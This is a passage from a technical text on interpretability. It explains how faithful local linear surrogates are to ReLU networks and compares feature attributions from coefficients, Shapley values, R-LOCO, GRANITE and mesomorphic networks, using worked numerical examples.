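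A ReLU network has no curvature inside its exact regions, so a surrogate whose boundaries match them loses no fidelity, as the house-price network showed. The formula applies when one surrogate region covers many exact ones, because many small bends together approximate a curve. Finally, correlated features can reduce the effective number of dimensions. If ten measurements of a house mostly reflect its size and age, the houses lie near a two-dimensional surface in the ten-dimensional space, and only the regions near that surface matter.

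### The cost of more regions

A linear model with ten features has eleven parameters, so a reader would have 11,264 parameters to examine across 1,024 regions. Fitting them takes at least eleven inputs per region, or 11,264 in total, and with only that many, each model would pass exactly through its eleven points.

The coefficients also become noisier if the surrogate learns from true labels. Suppose we spread n inputs evenly between 0 and 1, divide them among K equal regions, and observe labels with a noise of standard deviation s. Each region gets n/K inputs with a variance of 1/(12K²), so the standard error of its slope is

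$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{12K^3}{n}}$$

Doubling the number of regions makes the slope error from noise 2.8 times as large. With 1,000 inputs, noise of 0.1 and the function x², four regions give a typical slope error of 0.14 from curvature and 0.09 from noise. Using ten regions reduces the curvature error to 0.06 but raises the noise error to 0.35. A similar trade-off may explain why REALM's error on the bike data was lowest at ten regions.

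A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs avoids label noise, and we can query the network for more points. However, the new points may lie where real inputs never occur, and ripples or steps in the network's output that are smaller than the region can still distort the fitted slopes.

### Jumps at the boundaries

The size of the jump between two separately fitted linear models depends on where the boundary lies. When we fit x² on two equal regions, both lines are 0.042 too low at the boundary, x = 0.5, so there is no jump. If we split at 0.7 instead, the left region is wider and its line has the larger error at the boundary. The left line gives 0.408 there and the right line gives 0.475, while the true value is 0.49. When x rises from 0.69 to 0.71, the surrogate's output rises by 0.091, more than three times the true 0.028. Most of that rise comes from the jump, which neither line's slope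 reflects.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that every ReLU network is a continuous piecewise linear function, so neighboring exact pieces agree along their shared boundary. Their coefficients can therefore differ only in the direction perpendicular to that boundary. In the four-triangle network, crossing the line x₁ = x₂ changes the coefficients from (1, 3) to (2, 2), a difference of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the line.

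The same restriction would be severe for a decision tree. The boundary of a split on area is perpendicular to the area axis, so if the output can't jump at the boundary, only the coefficient for area can change there. If the tree splits on area because age matters more for large houses than for small ones, the coefficient for age has to change at the boundary, so the output has to jump for most ages. Trees with linear leaves are often used to model this kind of interaction, so some of their jumps are unavoidable.

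Several methods remove or shrink the jumps between pieces, but each has a drawback. *Parameter Estimation and Inference in a Continuous Piecewise Linear Regression Model* (2025) fits all the pieces together and requires them to meet, so the data in one region can affect the coefficients in another. *Convolutional Model Trees* (2025) averages trees whose boundaries are shifted against each other, with weights that let one tree take over where another reaches a boundary. This makes the output smooth, but, as with a gate, no single linear model gives the slope at an input. Some older tree methods blend each leaf's model with those of the nodes above it, which makes the jumps smaller but has a similar drawback.

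Seppäläinen and colleagues report fidelity alongside an instability measure that can be used to check a surrogate for abrupt changes. The measure applies each input's local model to that input's five nearest neighbours and averages the loss against the black box. If the loss is much higher on the neighbours than on the input itself, the local model doesn't match the black box even a short distance away.

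### Shrinking the neighbourhood in experiments

In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage (the size of the area it is supposed to explain). They trained a neural network on the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points, and chose one input to explain. They drew circles of different sizes around that input, sampled 2,000 points in each, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's classes.

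The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest of the four circles and negative in the smaller ones, where the surrogate agreed with the network more often. The two smallest circles gave nearly the same results. On diabetes data with more features, surrogates for smaller areas tended to be more faithful and to need fewer features. These are small demonstrations, but they suggest that if a coefficient changes sign when the region shrinks, the original region is too wide to support a claim about the direction of the effect at that input.

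Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't always help LIME. They explained a random forest trained on wine data and varied the bandwidth, which is the width σ in LIME's weights. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. LIME generates its points without regard to the bandwidth and weights them afterwards, so at 0.1 nearly all the weight was on the wine being explained, and a single point can't determine a slope.

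S-LIME instead draws the points from a distribution that narrows with the bandwidth and gives them equal weight. As the bandwidth shrinks, its coefficients approach the gradient, provided that the model has one. Here are the average R² values for neural networks, with the bandwidth that suited each method best:

| Data | Network | S-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | one hidden layer | 0.97 | 0.72 |
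| Compas (criminal justice) | one hidden layer | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| FordA (time series) | ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| StarlightCurves (time series) | ResNet | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | VGG16 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| MNIST (digits) | VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Gaudel and colleagues seem to have measured each method's R² on its own neighbourhood, so the two columns may describe areas of different sizes. A test with a known answer is more convincing. When the black box was a logistic regression on the Compas data, S-LIME found all of the features the regression used, and LIME found 52% of them.

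They also observed that R² tends to peak at the bandwidth where the surrogate identifies the most relevant features, and they recommend using R² to choose the bandwidth. This is compatible with the x² example, because a linear fit can identify the right feature and still have the wrong slope for it.

The best bandwidths for three inputs to the same ResNet were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so a surrogate with equally wide regions would suit some of these inputs badly. Very small neighbourhoods were useless for decision trees, because the exact local slope of a tree's output is zero almost everywhere.

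Studies seem to disagree about whether smaller neighbourhoods give less stable results. Gaudel and colleagues cite a finding by Visani and colleagues that LIME's explanations become less stable as the bandwidth shrinks. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a new sample of 200 points, and found that the scores varied slightly less at small radii. The results probably differ because a small bandwidth leaves LIME with few points that carry much weight, while Poyiadzi and colleagues always used 200. If so, the instability comes from having too few points rather than from the small area.

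More recently, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the error at six neighbourhood widths on five data sets. They compared LIME with LEMON, which fits a linear model to points drawn directly from the neighbourhood, and with their own method, HF-LIME. HF-LIME uses the same sampling as LEMON but fits a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), so its surrogate can bend. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted probability for a neural network with three hidden layers on wine data with 13 features:

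| Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

LEMON's error grows 20-fold as the width increases from 0.1 to 0.5, close to the 25-fold growth that the square law predicts. Beyond 0.5 it grows much more slowly, presumably because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. On the diabetes data, the same increase from 0.1 to 0.5 only doubles the error, from 0.015 to 0.031. The square law assumes constant curvature, and a real network's curvature can be far from constant.

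At the smallest width, adding hinge terms didn't help on the wine data because a linear fit was already good. At a width of 0.5, HF-LIME's error was almost two thirds lower than LEMON's, but the reader has to interpret several hinge terms instead of one coefficient per feature.

### The same surrogate on different test points

The x² example shows how strongly a fidelity score depends on the test points. The line x − 1/6 has an R² of 0.94 between 0 and 1, 0.53 between 0 and 2, and about −59 between 0 and 0.2. The last is so low because x² hardly varies in that range, so even moderate errors are huge by comparison.

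*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) makes this dependence part of the definition. For yes-or-no features, it computes the fidelity error over a family of distributions around one input, in which each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). At σ = 0 this probability is one half, so all inputs are equally likely. As σ grows, the distribution concentrates on the original input. With ten features and σ = 2, about 28% of the sampled points are identical to it.

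Laugel and colleagues found that LIME's local fidelity on the half-moons data was clearly worse in small balls than in larger ones. LIME's boundary between the classes followed the overall shape of the data even where the black box's boundary ran in a different direction. They proposed finding the nearest point that the black box puts in the other class and sampling around it. This raised average local fidelity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, from 0.67 to 0.85 on credit data and from 0.64 to 0.79 on news data. Tuning LIME's kernel width instead gave only 0.70 and 0.67.

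The choice of test points can also favour one method. Shrestha and colleagues drew their 50,000 test points the same way LEMON and HF-LIME draw their training points, while LIME samples from the whole data set. At a width of 4.0, LIME's error was 0.811, which is worse than always answering 50%, since that answer can never be off by more than 0.5. LIME was probably extrapolating far beyond its training points. It did fail this test, but the result is weak evidence about how well it does on wines that resemble the data.

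An absolute error can also be low simply because the classifier's output barely varies. On the liver data in the same study, LEMON's error for a naive Bayes classifier was 0.295 at a width of 0.3 and 0.003 at a width of 4.0. The classifier probably gives nearly the same probability almost everywhere in the larger area, so a constant would fit as well as a linear model, and the hundredfold drop in error is unlikely to mean that a linear model describes that area better.

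Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how fidelity varies between income groups. He trained a network to predict California house values, using only districts in the middle 80% by income, and fitted a single linear surrogate to it. Fidelity R² was about 0.65 for both the middle 80% and the top 10%, but 0.289 for the bottom 10%. Eshbaugh takes the low figure as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there. R² could also be lower there because the network's outputs vary less among poor districts, as x² does between 0 and 0.2.

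In the top 10%, the surrogate predicted the true values better than the network did, although its fidelity was no higher than in the middle. On medical insurance costs, by contrast, a linear surrogate had a fidelity R² of 0.92 but an accuracy R² of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

The last drop, from 0.78 to 0.67, is suspiciously large. If all the models had used the same distribution of inputs, it could come only from the part of the network's error that is linear in the features. That part would make up 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13, so a simple linear correction would raise the network's accuracy to about 0.98. It seems more likely that differences between samples or fitting procedures contributed to the drop.

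### What a fidelity report should state

Suppose a surrogate for house prices has 20 equally common regions. In 19 of them the typical error is 2,000, and in the last it is 20,000. If the network's prices have a standard deviation of 50,000, the overall R² is still 0.99, and nothing in that figure warns the owners of one house in twenty. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that reports on local surrogates describe the valid region and the distribution of the perturbed inputs, and that users check a neighbourhood R² and the stability under small changes of the input or random seed. For a surrogate with several regions, a useful report would contain:

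- **The reference model.** This means the exact network and the output that the surrogate imitates, such as a logit or a probability. Accuracy on the true labels belongs in a separate column.
- **The sampling distribution.** Readers need to know whether the test points are real inputs kept out of the fitting or artificial ones, how the artificial ones were generated, and how many there are.
- **The measure.** Seppäläinen and colleagues, for example, define fidelity as a loss, so lower is better, while a higher R² is better. An absolute error should come with the standard deviation of the network's outputs.
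- **The error in each region**, with the number of test inputs behind it. Absolute errors work better here than R², which is undefined where the output is constant, as in the house-price network below 50 square metres.
- **The worst region**, its share of the inputs, and the largest single error found in it.
- **The slopes and jumps.** Where the network has a gradient, one can compare it with the coefficients at the test points. Otherwise, one can change a feature by a realistic amount and compare the change in the network's output with the change in the surrogate's, including for inputs that cross a boundary.

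## Do the coefficients measure feature importance?

Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, note that US lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. Even if the bank has an exact local linear model for the applicant's region, "main factors" can mean several things:

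- the features whose small changes would move the score most, which the coefficients give
- the features that account for the difference between this applicant's score and a baseline, such as a typical applicant's score
- the features that put the applicant in this region, and so determine which coefficients apply

A feature can come first by one of these standards and last by another.

### Shapley values in the four-triangle network

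Shapley values are a popular way to divide up the difference from a baseline. We start at the baseline, switch the features to the input's values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so we average over all possible orders. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left(f(x_{S \cup i}) - f(x_S)\right)$$

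where x_S is a mixed input that takes the features in S from the input and the rest from the baseline.

Take the four-triangle network from earlier at the input (1, 0.5), with (0, 0) as the baseline. There are four combinations:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If we switch x₁ first, the output falls by 1, then rises by 1.5 when we switch x₂. If we switch x₂ first, the output doesn't change, then rises by 0.5 when we switch x₁. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25, and that of x₂ is (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

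But the coefficients at (1, 0.5) are 1 and 3, so x₁ has a positive coefficient and a negative Shapley value. Both are correct. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output by 0.1, but raising x₁ from 0 to 1 while x₂ is still 0 moves the input through the bottom triangle, where the coefficient of x₁ is −1.

We can calculate how much of each Shapley value comes from other regions. The Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values, so we can split the network into the right triangle's linear model and the network's departure from it, and score each part:

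| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient × difference from baseline | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Departure from the linear model | −1.25 | −0.75 | −2 |
| Shapley value | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

At the baseline, the right triangle's formula gives −1.5, but the network's output is 0.5. The second row divides this gap of 2 between the features. Someone who reported only the first row would be explaining a difference of 2.5, which isn't the actual difference between the network's outputs.

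### When the two accounts agree

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that if every mixed input lies in the same region as the input, a feature's Shapley value equals its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. With (0.9, 0.4) as the baseline, for example, all four combinations lie in the right triangle, so the Shapley values at (1, 0.5) are 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

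The contributions given by the coefficients can differ from the Shapley values even when the input and the baseline share a region. The points (1, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5) are both in the right triangle, but mixing their coordinates gives (0.6, 0.9), which is in the top triangle. The coefficients give contributions of 0.4 and 1.2, whereas the Shapley values are 0.55 and 1.05. This can't happen when the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because mixing the coordinates of two points in such a box gives another point in the box. So for a tree with linear leaves, the contributions equal the Shapley values whenever the input and the baseline fall in the same leaf.

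Villani and McBurney expect that replacing a feature's value will usually move the input to another region, and they give a formula for that case that uses the linear model of every mixed input. They present their approach as a fast way to compute exact Shapley values, and it is fast when all the mixed inputs lie in one region. Otherwise, the formula sums over all subsets of features. For the spam data, which has 57 features, that means about 10¹⁷ mixed inputs, so in practice one has to approximate the sum.

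### Units and correlated features

We can compare contributions and Shapley values between features because they are in the units of the output, but coefficients also depend on the features' units. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, as LIME-SUP-D does, removes the effect of the units, but the result depends on which inputs we use to calculate the standard deviation. For example, if the area of houses has a standard deviation of 40 square metres overall and 15 within a region, a coefficient of 2,000 becomes 80,000 or 30,000.

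A coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, which may rarely happen when features are correlated. Correlation also allows two networks to make similar predictions for nearly all real houses even if one relies on the area and the other on the number of rooms.

Shapley values are affected too, because they usually average over many baselines. Marginal Shapley values fill in the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, while conditional Shapley values use only cases that match the known ones. Suppose a network uses only the area of a house, not the number of rooms. The marginal value for rooms is then zero, but the conditional value usually isn't, because houses with more rooms tend to be larger. Filom and colleagues describe marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. The marginal version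 is the natural choice for explaining a network's computation, although it evaluates the network on unrealistic combinations of features.

### Features that determine the region

In the left triangle of the four-triangle network, both coefficients are zero and the output is always 0.5. Both features still matter, because this formula applies only when x₁ is less than x₂ and the two add up to less than 1. Ranking the features by their coefficients would leave out this effect.

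Starting from the input (0.2, 0.4), raising x₁ doesn't change the output until x₁ reaches 0.4. Raising x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the output to 0.3, and raising it further to 1 increases the output to 0.7. The house-price network is a simpler example. Below 50 square metres, the coefficient of the area is zero, yet the price is 150,000 only because the area is small.

Shapley values can give credit to features that determine the region, but the amount depends on the baseline:

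| Baseline | Output there | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

All these scores are for the input (0.2, 0.4), where the coefficients contribute nothing, so every nonzero score comes from outside the region. With (0.1, 0.3) as the baseline, all the mixed inputs stay in the left triangle and the scores are zero again.

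It is therefore safer to explain why an input is in its region by reporting the region's boundaries directly, as OpenBox does and as REALM's gate is meant to do for its groups. It also helps to report the change in each feature that would take the input across a boundary, along with the output some distance past the boundary, because a ReLU network's output doesn't jump at the boundary itself.

### Scores that draw on every region

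Within a region, a ReLU network's coefficients are constant and its contributions change linearly with the features. Filom and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values can be more complicated. Their example is a single ReLU unit, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both features between 0 and 1. If the features are independent and evenly spread, their general formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \frac{x_1^2 - (1-x_2)^2}{4} + \frac{\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{12}$$

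The squares appear because the formula averages the output over all values of the unknown feature, and the share of those values that turn the unit on also changes with the known feature.

Where x₁ is less than x₂, the output is always zero, but the Shapley values vary. At (0, 0.5) they are −0.146 for x₁ and −0.021 for x₂, and at (0.5, 1) they are swapped. This ranking makes sense because x₁ = 0 is enough to make the output zero at the first point, whatever x₂ is, and x₂ = 1 is enough at the second, whatever x₁ is. Yet both points are in the same region and have the same coefficients.

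Filom and colleagues attribute the curved formula to the slanted boundary. If a function is piecewise linear on boxes instead, its marginal Shapley values are also piecewise linear, on a finer grid of boxes. This is another advantage of tree-shaped surrogates over the exact regions.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, build scores from regions directly. They start with the simplest possible function, which equals 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and assign each feature a score for it. Any continuous function can be approximated by adding up many such boxes, so these scores determine the scores for the whole function, provided that scores add up and small changes to the function change them only slightly. For a ReLU network, the score of feature j at the input x is

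$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_P \mu_{j,x}(P)\,\left(a_P \cdot m_P + b_P\right)$$

Here a_P and b_P are the coefficients and intercept of region P, μ is the weight the chosen method gives the region, and m_P is the region's centre under that weighting. The formula sums the outputs at the centres of all the regions, so computing it requires listing the regions or approximating the sum by sampling.

One choice of weights keeps feature j at its actual value and spreads the others evenly over their range. At (1, 0.5) in the four-triangle network, fixing x₁ at 1 leaves a line entirely in the right triangle, so the average output is the value at the line's centre, 1. Fixing x₂ at 0.5 leaves a line that is half in the left triangle and half in the right one, so the average output is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The network's average output over the square is 0.667, so x₁ raises the output by 0.333 compared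 with that average and x₂ lowers it by 0.042. The Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) had the opposite signs.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that choosing an attribution method amounts to choosing these weights. They also argue that attribution methods give results close to the gradient times the difference from the baseline if they meet three common requirements: the scores sum to the difference in output, unused features get zero, and the scores for a sum of functions equal the sum of each function's scores. Their bound on the discrepancy is proportional to the function's largest curvature.

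They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the bends slightly, but the curvature at a bend grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes uninformative. The four-triangle network is a counterexample to the general claim of similarity. Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet all three requirements, yet they were −0.25 and 0.75, while the gradient method gave 1 and 1.5.

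### Should inactive coefficients count?

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider it a flaw that Shapley values draw on other regions. Their main example has six independent features, each evenly spread between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

When x₆ is negative, the output doesn't depend on x₃ or x₄. Their Shapley values are still x₃/4 and x₄/4, because the average includes cases where x₆ is unknown and might be positive. The active features, x₁ and x₂, get 3x₁/4 and 3x₂/4. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0.2 and x₃ and x₄ are both 0.8, the inactive features have Shapley values of 0.20 each and the active ones 0.15 each.

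Amoukou and Brunel prove a general formula for functions that are linear on boxes, when the features are independent. The formula implies that an input's Shapley values can depend on coefficients from regions that don't contain it. Amoukou and Brunel call the affected features irrelevant locally and globally, but by "globally" they mean only that the feature doesn't define any boundary. A feature that has a zero coefficient in every region and doesn't define any boundary still gets a Shapley value of zero.

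Crediting x₃ is misleading if the explanation is meant to show what the network computes at this input. But x₃ is relevant to how this input differs from an average one, because the average output includes cases where the network uses x₃.

Their alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), defines importance by prediction error:

1. Train one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it.
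2. For every input, record how much the error rises when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster inputs with similar patterns of increases.
4. Give all inputs in a cluster the cluster's average increase as their scores.

In the example, when x₆ is negative, the R-LOCO scores are 1/3 each for x₁, x₂ and x₆ and zero for the other features. So R-LOCO rates x₆ as important as the two active features, although its coefficient is zero in both regions. Unlike the coefficients, R-LOCO scores reflect a feature's role in determining the region.

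Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely inside one region, its scores don't depend on any other region's coefficients. Their proof covers features that don't define boundaries. The claim is false for x₆, because a model without x₆ has to average both formulas, and the increase in error depends on all four coefficients.

They tested the methods on three functions, 50 times each, and counted how many of the features with an active effect were among each method's top-ranked ones. They excluded features like x₆ that define regions:

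| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO with clusters of raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Leaving features out, one score for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO did best, and the quality of the clusters explains much of the remaining error. The 41% for Shapley values is surprisingly low. With the exact values above, the active features should take about 80% of the top two places, because their scores are weighted three times as heavily as those of the inactive features. The theorem therefore can't account for most of the failures, and the estimation or the scoring probably contributed.

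R-LOCO also has weaknesses. It can't separate regions whose coefficients differ only in sign, because it squares the errors. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function that equals x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative, and they suggest adding signed differences to the clustering. R-LOCO assigns a new input to the cluster whose members have the smallest total distance from it. As written, this rule favours small clusters, because a cluster of 10 has a smaller total than a cluster of 100 unless its members are at least ten times as far away on average.

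Two tests on real data compared R-LOCO with other methods by setting each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measuring how much the predictions of XGBoost models, not neural networks, worsened. On the diabetes data, predictions worsened most with R-LOCO's rankings. On the California housing data, R-LOCO was ahead for the top three features and slightly behind another regional method after that.

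### Choosing regions where methods agree

One can look for regions where attribution methods agree, instead of deciding which method is right. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreements to interactions and correlations between features.

The input (1, 0.5) shows the effect of interactions. With (0, 0) as the baseline, changing only x₁ lowers the output by 1. If x₂ has already changed to 0.5, changing x₁ raises the output by 0.5. Herbinger and colleagues call these the pure and the full effect. With two features, the Shapley value is their average. When features don't interact, all three are the same.

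GRANITE grows a decision tree whose splits reduce such disagreements. For the function 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is either −1 or 1 and x₁ averages zero, the pure effect of x₁ is zero and the full effect is 3x₁x₂. Splitting on x₂ creates one region where the effect of x₁ is 3x₁ and another where it is −3x₁, so the two measures agree within each region.

Correlations require different splits. In the same example, x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1 than when it is −1. A conditional method therefore gives x₄ some of the credit for x₃'s effect, while a marginal method doesn't. Splitting on x₃ removes this disagreement too, because x₃ is constant within each region.

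Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on the hourly bike rental data with three types of model, including a neural network. They learned the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. These are the averages for the neural network over five random seeds, as percentages of the disagreement without any splits:

| Disagreement between | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
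|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects on predictions | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Pure and full effects on accuracy | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Marginal and conditional effects on predictions | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Marginal and conditional effects on accuracy | 21% | 9% | 2% |

A few regions therefore remove most of each kind of disagreement. However, GRANITE minimised interactions and correlations separately, so the table doesn't show that one set of eight regions would achieve all four reductions. Herbinger and colleagues also acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may need many regions, as with SLIM's trees.

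Agreement within a region also has a drawback, because GRANITE compares each input with others in the same region and gives a score of zero to any feature that is constant there. On the bike data, one of its main splits was between working days and other days. Within a region of working days, the type of day scores zero, even though it determines the hourly pattern of rentals. A complete explanation therefore has to report the splits as well as the scores. The model also doesn't have to be linear within a region, so we can't assume that a single coefficient per feature describes it there.

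### What happens near a boundary

As we saw with OpenBox, the four-triangle network's coefficients change abruptly at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Here is how the scores compare on its two sides, again with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| | At (0.6, 0.41) | At (0.6, 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Coefficients | 1 and 3 | −1 and 1 |
| Coefficient × difference from baseline | 0.60 and 1.23 | −0.60 and 0.39 |
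| Shapley values | −0.385 and 0.215 | −0.405 and 0.195 |

The coefficient of x₁ changes sign, but each Shapley value moves by only 0.02. With a fixed baseline, Shapley values are averages of the network's outputs, and a ReLU network's outputs don't jump. This stability isn't guaranteed for surrogates that jump at their boundaries. R-LOCO's scores are constant within a region and can jump between regions. GRANITE's scores can also jump, because the comparison group changes from one region to the next.

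It is therefore useful to report an input's distance to its nearest boundary along with its coefficients. The point (1, 0.5) is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, from each unit's boundary. A short distance isn't always a problem, because the coefficients on the other side may be nearly the same. Comparing coefficients across neighbouring regions would show whether they are.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues proposed training networks to have wider regions, so that the coefficients stay constant over a larger area. A boundary is far away when a unit's weighted sum is far from zero and changes slowly with the features, so their training penalty encourages both. But like the constraints in OpenBox, this produces a different network. Wider regions also don't solve the problem of distant baselines, because a comparison with an average input can still cross many boundaries.

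### Networks that generate their own coefficients

Some networks produce a set of coefficients for every input. An Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Network, or IMN, takes an input x and outputs an intercept w₀(x) and one weight per feature. The prediction is then

$$f(x) = w_0(x) + \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j$$

The formula looks like a local linear model and reproduces the prediction exactly, but it only has to hold at one point, so many different weights are possible. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a target that equals x₁ + 3x₂. At the input (2, 4), the correct output is 14. The weights (1, 3) give 14, but so do (7, 0), which wrongly suggest that x₂ is irrelevant.

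Even if an IMN predicts perfectly everywhere, its weights need not be its slopes. When x changes, the weights change too, so the slope for feature j is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = w_j + \frac{\partial w_0}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x_j}$$

and the weight is only the first term. The frozen coefficients of language models had the same limitation.

IMNs also penalize the absolute size of the weights, which is meant to keep explanations short. Hammer and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse by favoring a single nonzero weight. Their example doesn't quite fit, because the penalty is 7 for the weights (7, 0) and 4 for the correct ones. But it is only 3.5 for (0, 3.5), which are also wrong. In general, among weights that give the same output, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest absolute value. If all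 the features are below 1 in absolute value, it is smallest when all the weight is on the intercept.

Their remedy, Local Fidelity Regularization, requires the weights at one input to predict the network's outputs nearby. For each training input x, it generates K points between x and neighbours that have the same class or a similar target value. It then adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(\tilde x_k) - w_0(x) - \sum_j w_j(x)\,\tilde x_{kj}\Big)^2$$

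At the nearby point (2, 5), for example, the correct output is 17. The weights (1, 3) predict 17 and incur no penalty, while (7, 0) still predict 14 and incur a penalty of 9.

Hammer and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two features and 2,000 training examples. They report the weights at one point, where the true slopes are known:

| | True | IMN | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
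| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Slope for x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Slope for x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error (mean squared) | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The ordinary IMN predicted almost as well as possible, but judging by its weights, neither feature had any effect. With the penalty, both slopes were within 2% of their true values, and the prediction error barely changed. This is only one point, but the difference is too large to be rounding or noise.

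On real OpenML data, Hammer and colleagues report that the penalty gave the IMN a higher AUC than the ordinary version and made it competitive with leading black-box models. At the settings they recommend, their fidelity ratio was generally 0.98 to 0.99, so the average mismatch between the weights and the network's nearby outputs fell by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. The ratio measures how consistent the network is with its own weights, not how accurately it predicts the true labels.

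The choice of neighbours could weaken the penalty. If the input, a neighbour and all the points between them have the same output, a local model with zero weights and the whole prediction in the intercept would incur no penalty. Points with different outputs are more informative about the slopes. The simulated example shows that "similar" targets can leave enough variation for the method to work. For classification, where neighbours come from the same class, also checking the weights against the network's gradient would be worthwhile.
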